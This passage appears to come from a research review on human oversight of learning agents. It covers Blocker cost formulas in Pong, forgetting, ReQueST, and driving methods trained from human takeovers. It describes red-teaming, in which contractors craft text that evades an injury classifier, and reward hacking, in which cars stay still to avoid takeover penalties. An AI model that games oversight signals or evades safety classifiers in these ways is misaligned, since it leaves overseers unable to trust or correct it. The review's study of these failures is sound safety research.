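Removing randomness from the agent's choices raised the rate of attempted catastrophic actions to 0.079, which suggests that chance was not the main cause. The rate may have risen because an agent without randomness repeats a bad choice every time once an update has ranked it highest. Only switching off learning lowered the rate. Even after the network had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept swinging, from one in a billion up to 0.3. Forgetting explains this pattern well, though some other instability in training could produce a similar one.

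The Blocker avoids this forgetting because its weights no longer change, as Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) note in a shorter version of the paper, but the agent it oversees keeps forgetting. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders expects that the agent will eventually stop proposing the blocked actions and should then be safe to use. The Pong test supports this only for an agent that has stopped learning and always takes its top-rated action, so the Blocker has to stay in every other case.

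Lipton and colleagues instead trained a second network, the fear model, to predict whether a catastrophe was a few steps away, and reduced the agent's learning target in proportion to the predicted risk. They stored dangerous states separately and drew half of each of the fear model's training batches from them, so these states never became rare in its training. On the slope, agents with a fear model soon stopped falling and did not start again. In the Atari game Seaquest, they scored higher than standard agents but had about as many catastrophes. The fear model also needs real catastrophes to learn from, whereas a person who blocks actions can supply the same kind of label before any harm is done.

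Researchers are still studying forgetting. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) treats it as a problem even for agents that learn a single task. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated cars learned four parking tasks one after another. Cars trained with PPO, which uses only fresh experience, forgot the earlier tasks. Cars trained with SAC, which uses a replay buffer, remembered them as long as the buffer held enough old samples.

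Large pretrained models forget less than small ones, according to *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026). The pretrained models are robot policies that start from a network already trained on images, text and robot data. When training on new tasks included 2% of the old data, their success rates on old tasks fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, compared with 40 to 50 for small models. With no old data, the pretrained models' success rates fell by about 70 points on one set of tasks.

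These models copied demonstrations, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The amounts of data also differ. An error that occurs once in 100,000 steps makes up 0.001% of an agent's experience. Even the pretrained models forgot nearly everything with 0.2% of the old data, which is 200 times as much.

### What the watching costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time with a short formula. Let t be the average time a person needs to judge one observation. If the Blocker's training set contains N_all observations, the person spends

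C = t × N_all

Most of those observations are harmless. The Blocker needs a certain number N of catastrophic ones, and the person has to sit through everything that comes between them. Let ρ be the number of observations per catastrophic observation. Then N_all = ρ × N, and

C = t × ρ × N

In Pong the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and the Blocker learned from 120 of them:

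C = 0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 s ≈ 4.4 hours

The cost was low because a beginner blunders constantly. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. Suppose the researchers had started with an agent that already played this carefully, perhaps because it had practised in a similar game:

C = 0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s ≈ 110 days

That is 110 days of nonstop supervision, or about 330 eight-hour working days, to teach a network to recognise the bottom of a screen. An agent that avoids a danger stops producing examples of it, so the agent forgets the danger and the person training a Blocker has almost nothing to label. Engineers would normally prefer to start with a competent agent, but by this formula a competent agent takes 600 times as much human time to supervise.

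Some dangers also appear late. All three forbidden outcomes can occur at the start of the game, so the person could leave early. But in Montezuma's Revenge, the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms, and an agent might need 100 million frames to reach them all. At 0.8 seconds per frame, someone would have to watch for about two and a half years. Even at 0.1 seconds, which Saunders and colleagues take as the limit of human speed, they would have to watch continuously for 116 days.

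When the Blocker can take over early, it saves a great deal of work. The 2018 version reports that a person labelled about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders in four hours, while the agent trained for 5 million. At that rate, watching the whole of training would have taken 500 hours. (The paper gives 125, which seems to be the number of four-hour sessions.)

An untrained agent's mistakes don't make an external rare event more frequent, so they don't lower ρ. If the technician's hand enters the workspace at one step in a million, ρ is 1,000,000 and, with the other numbers from Pong, C is about three years. Someone would have to stage the event, much as the researchers moved the ship in Space Invaders.

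### What newer methods change in the formula

Pretrained models could reduce N, the number of bad examples a classifier needs. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure alarm built on the internal activity of a pretrained robot policy. The researchers split that activity into features with a recognisable meaning, such as "the gripper is about to close", and fitted a weighted sum of them to detect failure. The policy already represents the gripper and nearby objects, so the alarm only has to learn which patterns go with failure. That should take fewer examples than training a network from scratch, as Saunders and colleagues did, but it still requires some failed attempts.

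*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) goes further and uses no failures. Its detector flags behaviour that departs from successful runs. In principle this makes N zero, but the detector can flag unfamiliar situations that are safe and miss dangerous ones that look familiar.

Neither alarm could replace the Blocker without changes. Ahmed and colleagues set their threshold so that few successful runs trigger a false alarm, but a Blocker must avoid misses, even if that means more false alarms. Their alarm also goes off only after the score has stayed high for several frames, which may be too late when only a last-second move can prevent a catastrophe.

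People can reduce the labelling time t by labelling in less detail. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses quick labels for whole robot runs and requires the exact moment of failure in only 15% of them. This method relies on recordings of failures that have already happened, so it suits simulators and harmless mistakes better than real catastrophes.

Letting a pretrained vision-language model do the judging could reduce t much further, but Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give a reason for caution in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*. They tested a safety score from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption, on a simulated racing car. The score dropped about 20 steps before a collision, but the drop was large when obstacles were far away and too small to distinguish from zero when they were near. Negating the "safe" captions barely changed the pattern. The score mostly measured how much the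 picture looked like a car on a racetrack, and a car often leaves its usual line before it hits something.

Such a score can still appear to work. In a companion study, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), Tetteh and Fleming added CLIP signals to the training of simulated cars. The share of episodes with very high collision costs fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in the densest traffic but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest setting. The tests covered CLIP and, in the study of the safety score, one other small model, so the strongest current models may do better. An engineer would have to test any model on labelled near misses before letting it replace the person.

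The remaining term, ρ, tends to rise as agents improve. Saunders and colleagues note that a data-efficient agent reaches every part of the task sooner, which shortens the time a person must watch in a game like Montezuma's Revenge, but it also learns sooner to avoid the catastrophes that the Blocker needs to see. A pretrained policy may start with a high ρ, like the careful Pong player. Engineers can lower ρ by searching for catastrophes, or they can let the person stop watching and have the agent call for help in unfamiliar situations.

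Robotics researchers have recently automated much of the work of intervening. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a model to detect when a robot has stopped making progress and steer it back. Across five tasks, it cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%, while the average success rate rose from 81% to 88%. Its successor, *UniIntervene++*, keeps adjusting its decisions as the policy improves. On another set of five tasks, it reduced human control to 0.77% of steps, compared with 54.03% for a method that relies on a person throughout. Both systems mainly deal with stalled or unproductive attempts, which are common and usually harmless. With UniIntervene++, a person still stands by to override the robot in an emergency, so the hours they spend watching, which C measures, may not fall.

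## Searching for rare failures so that people can judge them

The overseer in Pong had to wait for the agent to attempt a catastrophe, and the wait grew as the agent improved. Researchers can avoid much of this wait by producing the rare situation on purpose and asking a person about it. Two projects from 2019 to 2022 developed this idea, one in simple game worlds and one with text.

This kind of guidance is interactive, because each round of questions depends on what the system learned from earlier answers. But people judge clips of hypothetical behaviour or write inputs meant to fool a classifier. They don't steer an agent moment by moment, so this isn't live guidance in the strict sense.

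### Showing people behaviour that never happened

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. The method has five steps:

1. A neural network learns from recordings of the environment to predict what each action will lead to. Researchers call such a learned simulator a world model.
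2. A search program uses the world model to synthesise trajectories that would be informative for a person to judge.
3. The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Another network, the reward model, learns to predict the labels. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied with its predictions.
5. The agent plans with both networks. It simulates the results of possible actions in the world model, scores them with the reward model and acts on the best plan.

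In step 2, the program looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J measures how informative the trajectory is, p is its probability under the world model, and λ sets the weight given to realism. With a low λ, the search can reach stranger situations, but a person may not be able to understand the clips.

Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J. The first favours trajectories on which several copies of the reward model disagree, and the second favours states unlike those already labelled. The third favours the highest predicted reward, which exposes behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores as good. The fourth favours the lowest predicted reward, which brings up unsafe states. In a car-racing game, leaving out the fourth hurt results the most, because the car seldom reached unsafe states otherwise.

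The clearest result came from a flat map with a goal and a trap. The agent started far from the trap in training but close to it in the test. Methods that used human feedback only on behaviour in the training environment never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. With ReQueST, the reward model detected every unsafe state and the agent never entered one.

The conditions favoured ReQueST. A program supplied the labels in place of a person. The researchers also wrote this map's world model by hand and set λ to 0, so the search could put the agent anywhere, including inside the trap. When the agent started the test from the same corner as in training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods.

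### A 3D test with human contractors

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with real people at DeepMind. The agent saw a 3D arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge.

Twenty contractors each spent eight hours (160 person-hours in total) exploring the arena while trying not to fall. Their 15,000 recordings trained the world model. Labelling took another 10 person-hours. For each short clip, a contractor drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum near the edge. The first 500 clips showed random actions, and the next 200 came from a search for the highest and lowest predicted rewards.

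An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned to eat all three apples, but it fell more than 900 times in training even in the best case. ReQueST reduced unsafe events by a factor of 3 to 20, and the only ones left in training were falls by the contractors as they explored. The finished ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, while an agent moving at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes.

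With this method, people therefore spent most of their time exploring rather than waiting. About 94% of the hours went into the world model, which engineers could reuse for other tasks in the same arena. The contractors could share the work because anyone can walk around an arena, but Rahtz and colleagues point out that few people could safely explore what a helicopter can do.

The researchers also repeated the whole procedure without any recordings that contained a fall, so the world model never trained on one. The new agent was about as safe. This probably worked because contractors had marked the approach to the edge as bad, and an agent that avoids the approach also avoids the fall. Some dangers have no such approach; for example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the instant its gripper opens.

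The researchers also built a version in which the distance between two red blocks determined an ordinary agent's reward. The agent learned to push the blocks apart and mostly ignored the apples. ReQueST took its rewards from human judgements of the clips instead, and was the only method that could do the task.

The world model was the weakest part. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours. The predictions were too unreliable for the researchers to use them to check whether an agent was safe, so they had to run the agent in the arena. A small hand-written part of the reward also caused trouble. It gave a bonus when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped, which normally meant that the agent had eaten an apple, but the agent sometimes got the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

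### Searching for sentences that fool a classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which people searched for failures. One language model proposed the next sentence of a story, and a second was trained as a classifier to reject any sentence that introduced a physical injury. An injury that the classifier missed counted as a catastrophe. The goal of high-stakes reliability is to avoid even one such failure in use.

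The classifier first learned from about 166,000 labelled examples, mostly continuations of fan fiction. Contractors then wrote passages that described an injury but received a low injury score, which added 1,492 training examples. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased such passages to produce another 12,514. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This round added 4,904 examples.

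The researchers measured how long a contractor needed, on average, to find a new failure before and after all this training:

| Method of search | Original classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The search took about twice as long, but a contractor with the tool could still find a failure every 26 minutes. Performance on ordinary story text did not measurably change. The original and final classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injurious passages. Two misses are consistent with any true rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so a test of this size could have overlooked a large improvement. The miss rate was also low in large part because of a very strict threshold, at which the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless passages.

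Ziegler and colleagues conclude that the training made the classifier more robust to the attacks they had used, but did not eliminate failures. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as a passage that only implied a death. Researchers who used the same tool with different tactics found failures that were more blatant. The team later judged that the project fell well short of its aim. Some contractors had repeated a few simple tricks, so the classifier may have learned to recognise those tricks more than injuries in general.

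### Estimating how often a failure will occur

An engineer who finds a failure by searching knows that it can happen, but not how often to expect it. Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic address this problem for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows a given bad behaviour. A prompt with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will look safe in most tests, but if users send 10,000 such prompts, the chance of at least one bad response is 63%.

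The forecast relies on a pattern in the most dangerous prompts. Suppose that 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. With each tenfold increase in rarity, the exponent shrinks to two-thirds of its size, here from −6 to −4. If this pattern continues, the exponent will be about −2.67 for 1 prompt in 10,000 and −1.78 for 1 in 100,000, or a probability of about 1.7%. In practice, the researchers fit this trend to the ten highest-scoring prompts in the test.

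Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological instructions, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that the prompts in use resemble those in the test, and it requires a named behaviour to look for. They note that searching directly for failures also has problems, since people can look in the wrong place or find cases too rare to matter.

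*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a way to make the failure more common. In its main example, a language model has had extra training to write code that always takes the same time to compare passwords and similar secrets. The model fails when it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information. Two thousand samples typically contain no failures.

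The method compares the model before and after the extra training, and then exaggerates the difference in reverse. For each possible next word or word fragment,

log p_α = log p_before + α(log p_before − log p_after) − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model and 0 gives the original. Higher values push the model further from what the training taught it. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples failed. The word probabilities in those failures also reveal how quickly the failure rate changes with α, so the researchers can extend the trend back to −1.

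Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct measurement. The method can estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000 with about 1,000 labelled samples, while direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands. The engineers must already know which event to make more common, as with the simulated gusts of wind.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports on AI agents that devise training methods to reduce known failures in other models. It lists unknown or rare failures as an open problem because nobody has built a test for them. One proposal is to train a model to predict the failures of the next generation of models from those of earlier generations.

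### What the search cannot reach

Under ReQueST's search formula, rare external events are harder to reach than states the agent causes. The program can find a fall by trying different actions, but it can find a technician's hand in the robot's workspace only if the world model can produce one. If the world model gives the hand a probability of 1 in 10,000, including it lowers the second term by λ × ln 10,000, or about 9.2λ, and the hand must add enough information to the clip to outweigh that penalty. If no recording contains a hand, the probability may be close to zero and the penalty very large. Setting λ to 0 removes the penalty but does not train the world model to produce a hand. In the apple arena, the program varied only the agent's actions, so it could not directly cause unusual external events.

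Newer world models are trained on much more varied data. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapts Veo, a video generator trained on a large, varied collection of videos, to predict what a robot's cameras will see. An image editor adds hazards to a photograph of the robot's table, and the policy then acts in the generated video. The team found potentially unsafe behaviour this way and reproduced some of it with a real robot. They used the system to evaluate policies and did not train on the failures. An engineer could add a hand to such a scene without endangering anyone, but a person or another model must first think of adding it.

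A world model may also predict the consequences of actions wrongly. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object too early, and ran the altered actions to see which failed. A world model with further training on the standard data predicted success for about 80% of 484 failures from one set of simulated tasks. The figure was 90% on a physical arm. If ReQueST used such a model, people would see a clip of a task going well and label it as good.

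*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Its world model, fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations, produced realistic failures such as a robot arm stopping short of its target, and the researchers use simulated failures to train robot policies. The two findings are compatible because a model can simulate some failures well but miss most others. A model that matches a robot's overall success rate may also be wrong about why the robot fails, so *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests whether world models reproduce the reasons for failures and the conditions under which success turns into failure.

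Xu and colleagues partly repaired their models by training them on failures the team had deliberately produced. False predictions of success fell to between 30% and 43% in simulation and to 33% on the physical arm. The model learned more from these failures than from the same number that a robot policy had made by itself. Each deliberate failure began exactly like a successful attempt, so the model could learn which change in the action had caused it to fail.

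The repair carried over only partly to other tasks, and the model still could not distinguish success from failure on one group of them. On the tasks used for the repair, it also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful attempts, up from 31%. The researchers also had to produce real failures to get the data, which is acceptable when a robot drops a cup but not when it could injure a technician's hand.

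## Simulator studies in which people take the wheel or score each move

Nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash, so researchers can put a person at the wheel and let a half-trained agent make mistakes in traffic. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) recruited 40 people for a series of such experiments, reported in *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*. The agent steered a car along a two-lane road, where it had to overtake three slower vehicles and avoid two pedestrians who crossed from varying points. An episode ended at the finish line or at the first collision. Participants could take over at any time by turning the steering wheel more than five degrees, and the agent regained control once the wheel had been still for 0.2 seconds.

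### From a turn of the wheel to a change in the policy

The agent learned with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its critic estimates Q(s, a), the future reward after action a in state s, and its policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. During a takeover, the person's action replaces the agent's:

a = I · a_human + (1 − I) · a_agent

Here I is 1 while the person steers and 0 otherwise. A program stores the outcome like any other experience, so the critic learns where the person's action led. Wu and colleagues also changed the loss that trains the policy:

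loss = −Q(s, μ(s)) + I · ω · (a_human − μ(s))²

In this formula, μ(s) is the action the policy would choose. The left-hand term is the usual one and favours actions with a high Q. The other is an imitation term, which pulls the policy towards the person's action with a strength of ω. That strength depends on the critic's opinion of the person:

ω = λᵏ · (max(exp(Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, μ(s))), 1) − 1)

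If the critic assigns a value of 2.0 to the person's steering and 1.5 to the agent's, the bracket is e^0.5 − 1, or about 0.65, and the policy moves towards the person's action. If the values are reversed, the bracket is zero and the policy does not copy the person, so a clumsy correction need not do lasting harm. The factor λᵏ, where k is the episode number and λ is slightly below 1, reduces the pull as the agent gains experience.

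Both parts of ω could weaken human guidance in rare situations. The critic has little data on a situation that has rarely occurred, so it may wrongly rate the agent's action higher when the person knows better. The decay also gives later corrections less weight. If λ were 0.99, a correction made in episode 400 would have less than 2% of the influence of one made at the start.

In a follow-up, *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) used the same comparison to decide how often training revisits each correction. This keeps a few human steps from getting lost among the agent's own. A correction that the critic undervalues is less likely to be selected but stays in use.

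### What the participants' steering achieved

In the main comparison, ten licensed drivers guided agents that used the new method and two earlier ones, without knowing which method each agent used. One earlier method gives the imitation term a fixed weight. The other, modelled on the Atari blocking method HIRL, uses the person's actions to train only the critic. By the end of training, reward was 31.9% better than plain TD3's with the new method, 14.2% better with the fixed-weight method and 7.1% better with the critic-only method.

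These percentage gains depend on where the designers set zero. The rewards were negative, averaging −0.488 over all of training for the new method and −0.597 for plain TD3, so a gain means a smaller penalty. The ranking of the two earlier methods also depended on the measure. Agents trained with the critic-only method had the lower reward but lasted longer before an episode ended, averaging 81.5 steps against 78.0.

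The critic-only method had a clearer weakness when people guided an agent that could already drive. Participants helped for ten episodes, and the agent then drove 20 more alone. During the guided episodes, all three methods earned average rewards between 1.02 and 1.06. When the agent drove alone, the average was 0.92 with the new method, 0.76 with the fixed weight and 0.19 with the critic-only method. Wu and colleagues explain that the critic had learned to rate the person's action highly, but the policy made only small adjustments around its earlier behavior and never reached that action. The imitation term moves the policy there directly.

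Agents reached the same level of final reward when people watched only part of the time. In the intermittent condition, people could guide only 30 of every 100 episodes, and their screens were off for the rest. They steered for 14.9% of all steps, compared with 25.0% when they watched continuously, and reported a lighter workload. In the episodes without human steering, agents from the continuous condition averaged −0.26 and those from the intermittent condition −0.42, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064). With ten participants, it remains possible that continuous watching has a modest advantage. An external event that occurs once in the 500 training episodes would also have a 70% chance of happening while the screen was off.

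Driver skill made no significant difference either, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the method makes no special demands on the people who guide it, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Agents guided by people who had practised on the simulator for half an hour averaged −0.21, compared with −0.48 for agents whose guides had not practised. The gap is more than one and a half times the standard deviation of either group, yet the reported p-value is 0.11. The practised drivers also all had licences, while half of the others did not, so the comparison mixed two kinds of skill.

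The separate test of driving licences compared five people who had one with five who didn't. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about two standard deviations, which is very large for an effect of human skill. Everyone in the study, licensed or not, could also steer away from an obstacle.

Finally, the researchers tested the trained agents without help in five scenarios not used in training. One was an empty road, and another added motorcycles and a bus. The new method succeeded in every run. Plain TD3 and DAgger each succeeded in 84.6% of runs, the critic-only method in 76.9%, behaviour cloning in 73.1% and the fixed-weight method in 65.3%. These percentages are consistent with 26 runs per method. If that is the number, plain TD3 failed four times, and the new method's lead over it could be due to chance.

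Both earlier guided methods did worse here than plain TD3, although they had done better in training. Wu and colleagues suggest that some poor human actions disrupted the agents' learning. Live guidance can therefore speed up training and still leave an agent less able to cope with unfamiliar traffic.

### Learning from takeovers without a written reward

Wu and colleagues still had to write a reward, because the critic uses one to evaluate both the agent and the person. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) removed that requirement. Its method, HACO, treats each takeover as a comparison between two actions in the same state. Training raises the value of the action the person took and lowers the value of the action the agent proposed. The researchers call the result a proxy value because it stands in for a value learned from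 rewards. The usual reinforcement learning update, without the reward term, then spreads these values to earlier steps.

The policy maximises

Q(s, a) + H(π) − Q_int(s, a)

Q is the proxy value. H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which measures how varied its actions are and encourages the agent to explore wherever the person does not object. Q_int is the expected future penalty for takeovers, which trains the agent to need less help.

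Li and colleagues trained agents in MetaDrive, a simulator that automatically generates road layouts with traffic, cones and warning triangles in the way. They used 50 scenes for training and another 50 for testing. SAC in the table is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which they trained with a written reward that included penalties for collisions. Intervention Weighted Regression copies human actions but gives extra weight to those from takeovers.

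| Method | Data used in training | Collisions in training | Success in new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 steps, 8,316 of them steered by a person | 30 | 83% |
| SAC | 1,000,000 steps | 2,768 | 82% |
| Behaviour cloning | 36,000 steps of human driving | none | 1% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 steps | 38 | 4% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 50,000 steps | 77 | 64% |

HACO matched SAC with about 3% of the experience and 1% of the collisions, after about 50 minutes of supervision. The comparison with the other guided methods is less reliable because the researchers ran each of them only once, with one person. Cloning had an hour of demonstrations, evidently too little for this task, and the test does not show how it would have done with more.

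How people intervened also affected the results. People usually escaped danger by slowing down, and the HACO agents drove slowly and often gave way at junctions. Frequent, short takeovers worked better than rare, long ones. In a single trial with rare, long takeovers, success fell to about 40%.

### A car that learned to stand still

Penalizing an agent each time a person takes over can fail to teach it to drive well enough to be left alone. When Li and colleagues subtracted 1 point for each takeover, the car stayed at its starting point and never completed a test.

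Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) saw the same failure in *HAIM-DRL*. Their method extends HACO with a penalty for disrupting the traffic behind the car, and its agents normally reached their destination in 85% of tests. With a constant penalty for each takeover, success fell to 2%, and the car again remained where it started. One experienced driver supervised the training, and the researchers ran this version only once, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the earlier study found the same result.

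Both teams suspect the timing of takeovers. A person needs a moment to react, and by then the agent may already have begun to brake, in which case the penalty falls on the braking. If the timing of penalties has little to do with the mistakes, the agent can't learn what driving avoids penalties, and a stationary car probably gives the supervisor the least to correct.

HACO was supposed to avoid the errors people make when they write rewards, but the count of takeovers is itself a written reward. The engineer wants a car that drives well enough to need no help, but the formula rewards any car that receives none. Collision figures would not have exposed the problem, because in Huang and colleagues' test, collisions per episode fell from 0.76 to 0.44 when the car stopped driving.

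Removing the cost produced the opposite failure in both studies, and the agent drove straight for the edge of the road. The proxy value describes what the person and the agent achieve together, so driving off the road looked acceptable as long as someone always steered the car back, which nobody did in the tests.

HACO's solution is to charge for the takeover according to how far the two actions differ in direction:

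C = 1 − (a_agent · a_human) / (|a_agent| |a_human|)

Each action is a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. If both the person and the agent are braking in a straight line, the penalty C is 0, even if the takeover is late. If the agent accelerates while the person brakes, C is 2. The penalty applies only to the first step of a takeover, since the person controls the steps after it.

The takeover cost formula ignores how hard the agent and the person brake. If a child runs out and the person presses the brake to the floor, the cost is zero even if the agent only touches the brake. The takeover cost therefore doesn't help in this kind of emergency, though the proxy value can still distinguish the two actions.

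A constant penalty for takeovers can work when a written reward counterbalances it. In Wu and colleagues' follow-up, the agent lost 10 points at the start of each takeover. In one of the two tasks, a left turn across traffic, it also lost a point per step for every metre per second its speed differed from the 5 m/s target. A stationary car would therefore lose 10 points in two steps, or a fifth of a second, so the agent had nothing to gain by staying still to avoid takeovers.

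*RLIF* (2023) takes the reward entirely from the person's decision to intervene. The expert's own actions need not be close to ideal, because the agent can learn from that decision even when the correction is poor. The method uses an existing algorithm unchanged, though learning from a mixture of human and agent data is not always easy. The partly trained agent also has to act in the world, which removes one of the usual safety advantages of imitation.

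When an agent is rewarded for avoiding interventions, the supervisor defines the task by choosing when to intervene. If they step in only when they see danger, an agent that does nothing may earn a perfect score. They must therefore also intervene when the agent stalls, drives too timidly or makes no progress.

### Labels that spread to other states, tested on real robots

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, give the proxy value fixed targets. Their method, PVP, can train agents with several kinds of controller, and one of its tests was driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. At each takeover, training reduces

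(Q(s, a_human) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_agent) + 1)²

The person's action should have a value of 1 and the agent's rejected action a value of −1. Steps without a takeover have no label, so an action there gets the value of the best action available at the next step, multiplied by γ, the discount for distant rewards. With γ = 0.99, an action that leads directly to a step worth 1 gets 0.99, and one ten steps earlier gets about 0.90.

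Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, added an imitation term to the method and used it outside the simulator. They trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch, each with about seven minutes of supervision. In one task, the wheeled robot moved along a corridor while avoiding people and obstacles. In another, each robot followed a walking person from about four metres away. They compared the method with behaviour cloning on roughly the same number of steps.

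Peng and colleagues tested several sudden events separately, with 20 trials of each:

| Event | Robot | Behaviour cloning | Training with takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person steps into the robot's path | Wheeled | 60% | 100% |
| The person it follows stops suddenly | Wheeled | 45% | 85% |
| The person it follows stops suddenly | Four-legged | 80% | 100% |
| The person it follows turns sharply | Four-legged | 0% | 100% |

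These are large differences, but 20 successes out of 20 are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

During training, the researchers had people walk across the corridor and sometimes block the robot's path. This made such encounters common, though they might be rare for a delivery robot in ordinary use. Because the researchers staged the encounters, the supervisor only had to show the robot how to respond.

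The sharp turn was different because nobody had demonstrated it in training. The cloned robot lost sight of the person and turned the wrong way. Its demonstrations contained almost no examples of losing the person, a rare state that the robot's own mistakes can cause. The supervisor's corrections had shown the other robot how to find the person again after such mistakes, which prepared it for an unfamiliar external event that caused the same problem. This practice can't help with events that cause problems the robot's own mistakes never do.

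### Scoring instead of steering

TAMER, an early method of evaluative feedback from 2009, trains a model to predict the person's rating of each action, and the agent then chooses actions with a high predicted rating. But ratings tend to drift. A trainer who praised a clumsy move on the first day may find it disappointing a week later. COACH, a later method, therefore treats a rating as a judgement of how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

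Both are usually limited to a few ratings such as good, neutral and bad. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, wanted finer judgements, so their trainers moved a mouse pointer up and down a scale while the agent played. The system reads the pointer at every step and adds the score to whatever reward the game gives:

r = r_human + r_game

To allow for human reaction time, it assigns each score to what the agent was doing one or two seconds earlier, depending on the game.

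While the person scores the agent's actions, a second neural network learns to predict the score from the state and the action. After ten minutes the person leaves, and this network provides the scores for another ten minutes of training.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults with no experience of the games or the algorithm. Most earlier studies of live scoring had fewer than ten participants, often including the system's designers. The agents played a bowling game, searched a maze for treasure, and chased an opponent through a maze. In the maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same learning algorithm without human scores, and it matched that algorithm's final success rate in less than half the time. In bowling it had only a slight advantage. Much of the benefit seems to have come from exploration, since after two minutes of scoring the guided agents already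 uncovered the treasure maze faster than the unguided ones.

The researchers also trained agents with a detailed reward formula, written by experts, that gave points for exploring until the target came into view and then for getting closer to it. They treated these agents' results as the upper limit for GUIDE. When someone can write such a formula, human scores are at best a noisy and slightly late version of it. Human scores are most useful when nobody can write the formula, a case these games did not test.

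The network that replaces the scorer is weak on rare events. Ten minutes of the treasure game contain about 40 full-length episodes, so the person has only a 33% chance of seeing an event that occurs once in 100 episodes. If the person never sees it, the network must later estimate its score from situations that may have little in common with it, and the agent will treat that estimate as a reward. Zhang and colleagues show examples of the network scoring new episodes sensibly, but do not test it on unusual ones.

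### What each method asks of someone who cannot do the task

A person who takes over must be able to perform the task, which was easy to overlook in the driving studies because most adults are familiar with driving. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that the supervisor recognises danger most of the time and rarely makes an unsafe move after taking control. Someone who had never flown a helicopter, for example, could not meet either condition when supervising one.

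The methods differ in how much harm a bad correction does. HACO and PVP raise the value of whatever the person did, because they have no other standard to judge it by. Wu and colleagues' critic can assign a low value to a poor correction, but only because a written reward scores the outcome. *RLIF* relies mainly on the timing of a takeover, so the person needs good judgement more than skill at the controls, although they must still bring a real machine to safety.

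A person who scores an agent's moves doesn't have to take control, but the agent must find better actions by itself. Li and colleagues point out that nothing protects the agent during this search, since a low score arrives after the dangerous move. Scoring therefore suits simulators and harmless tasks better than robots working near people.

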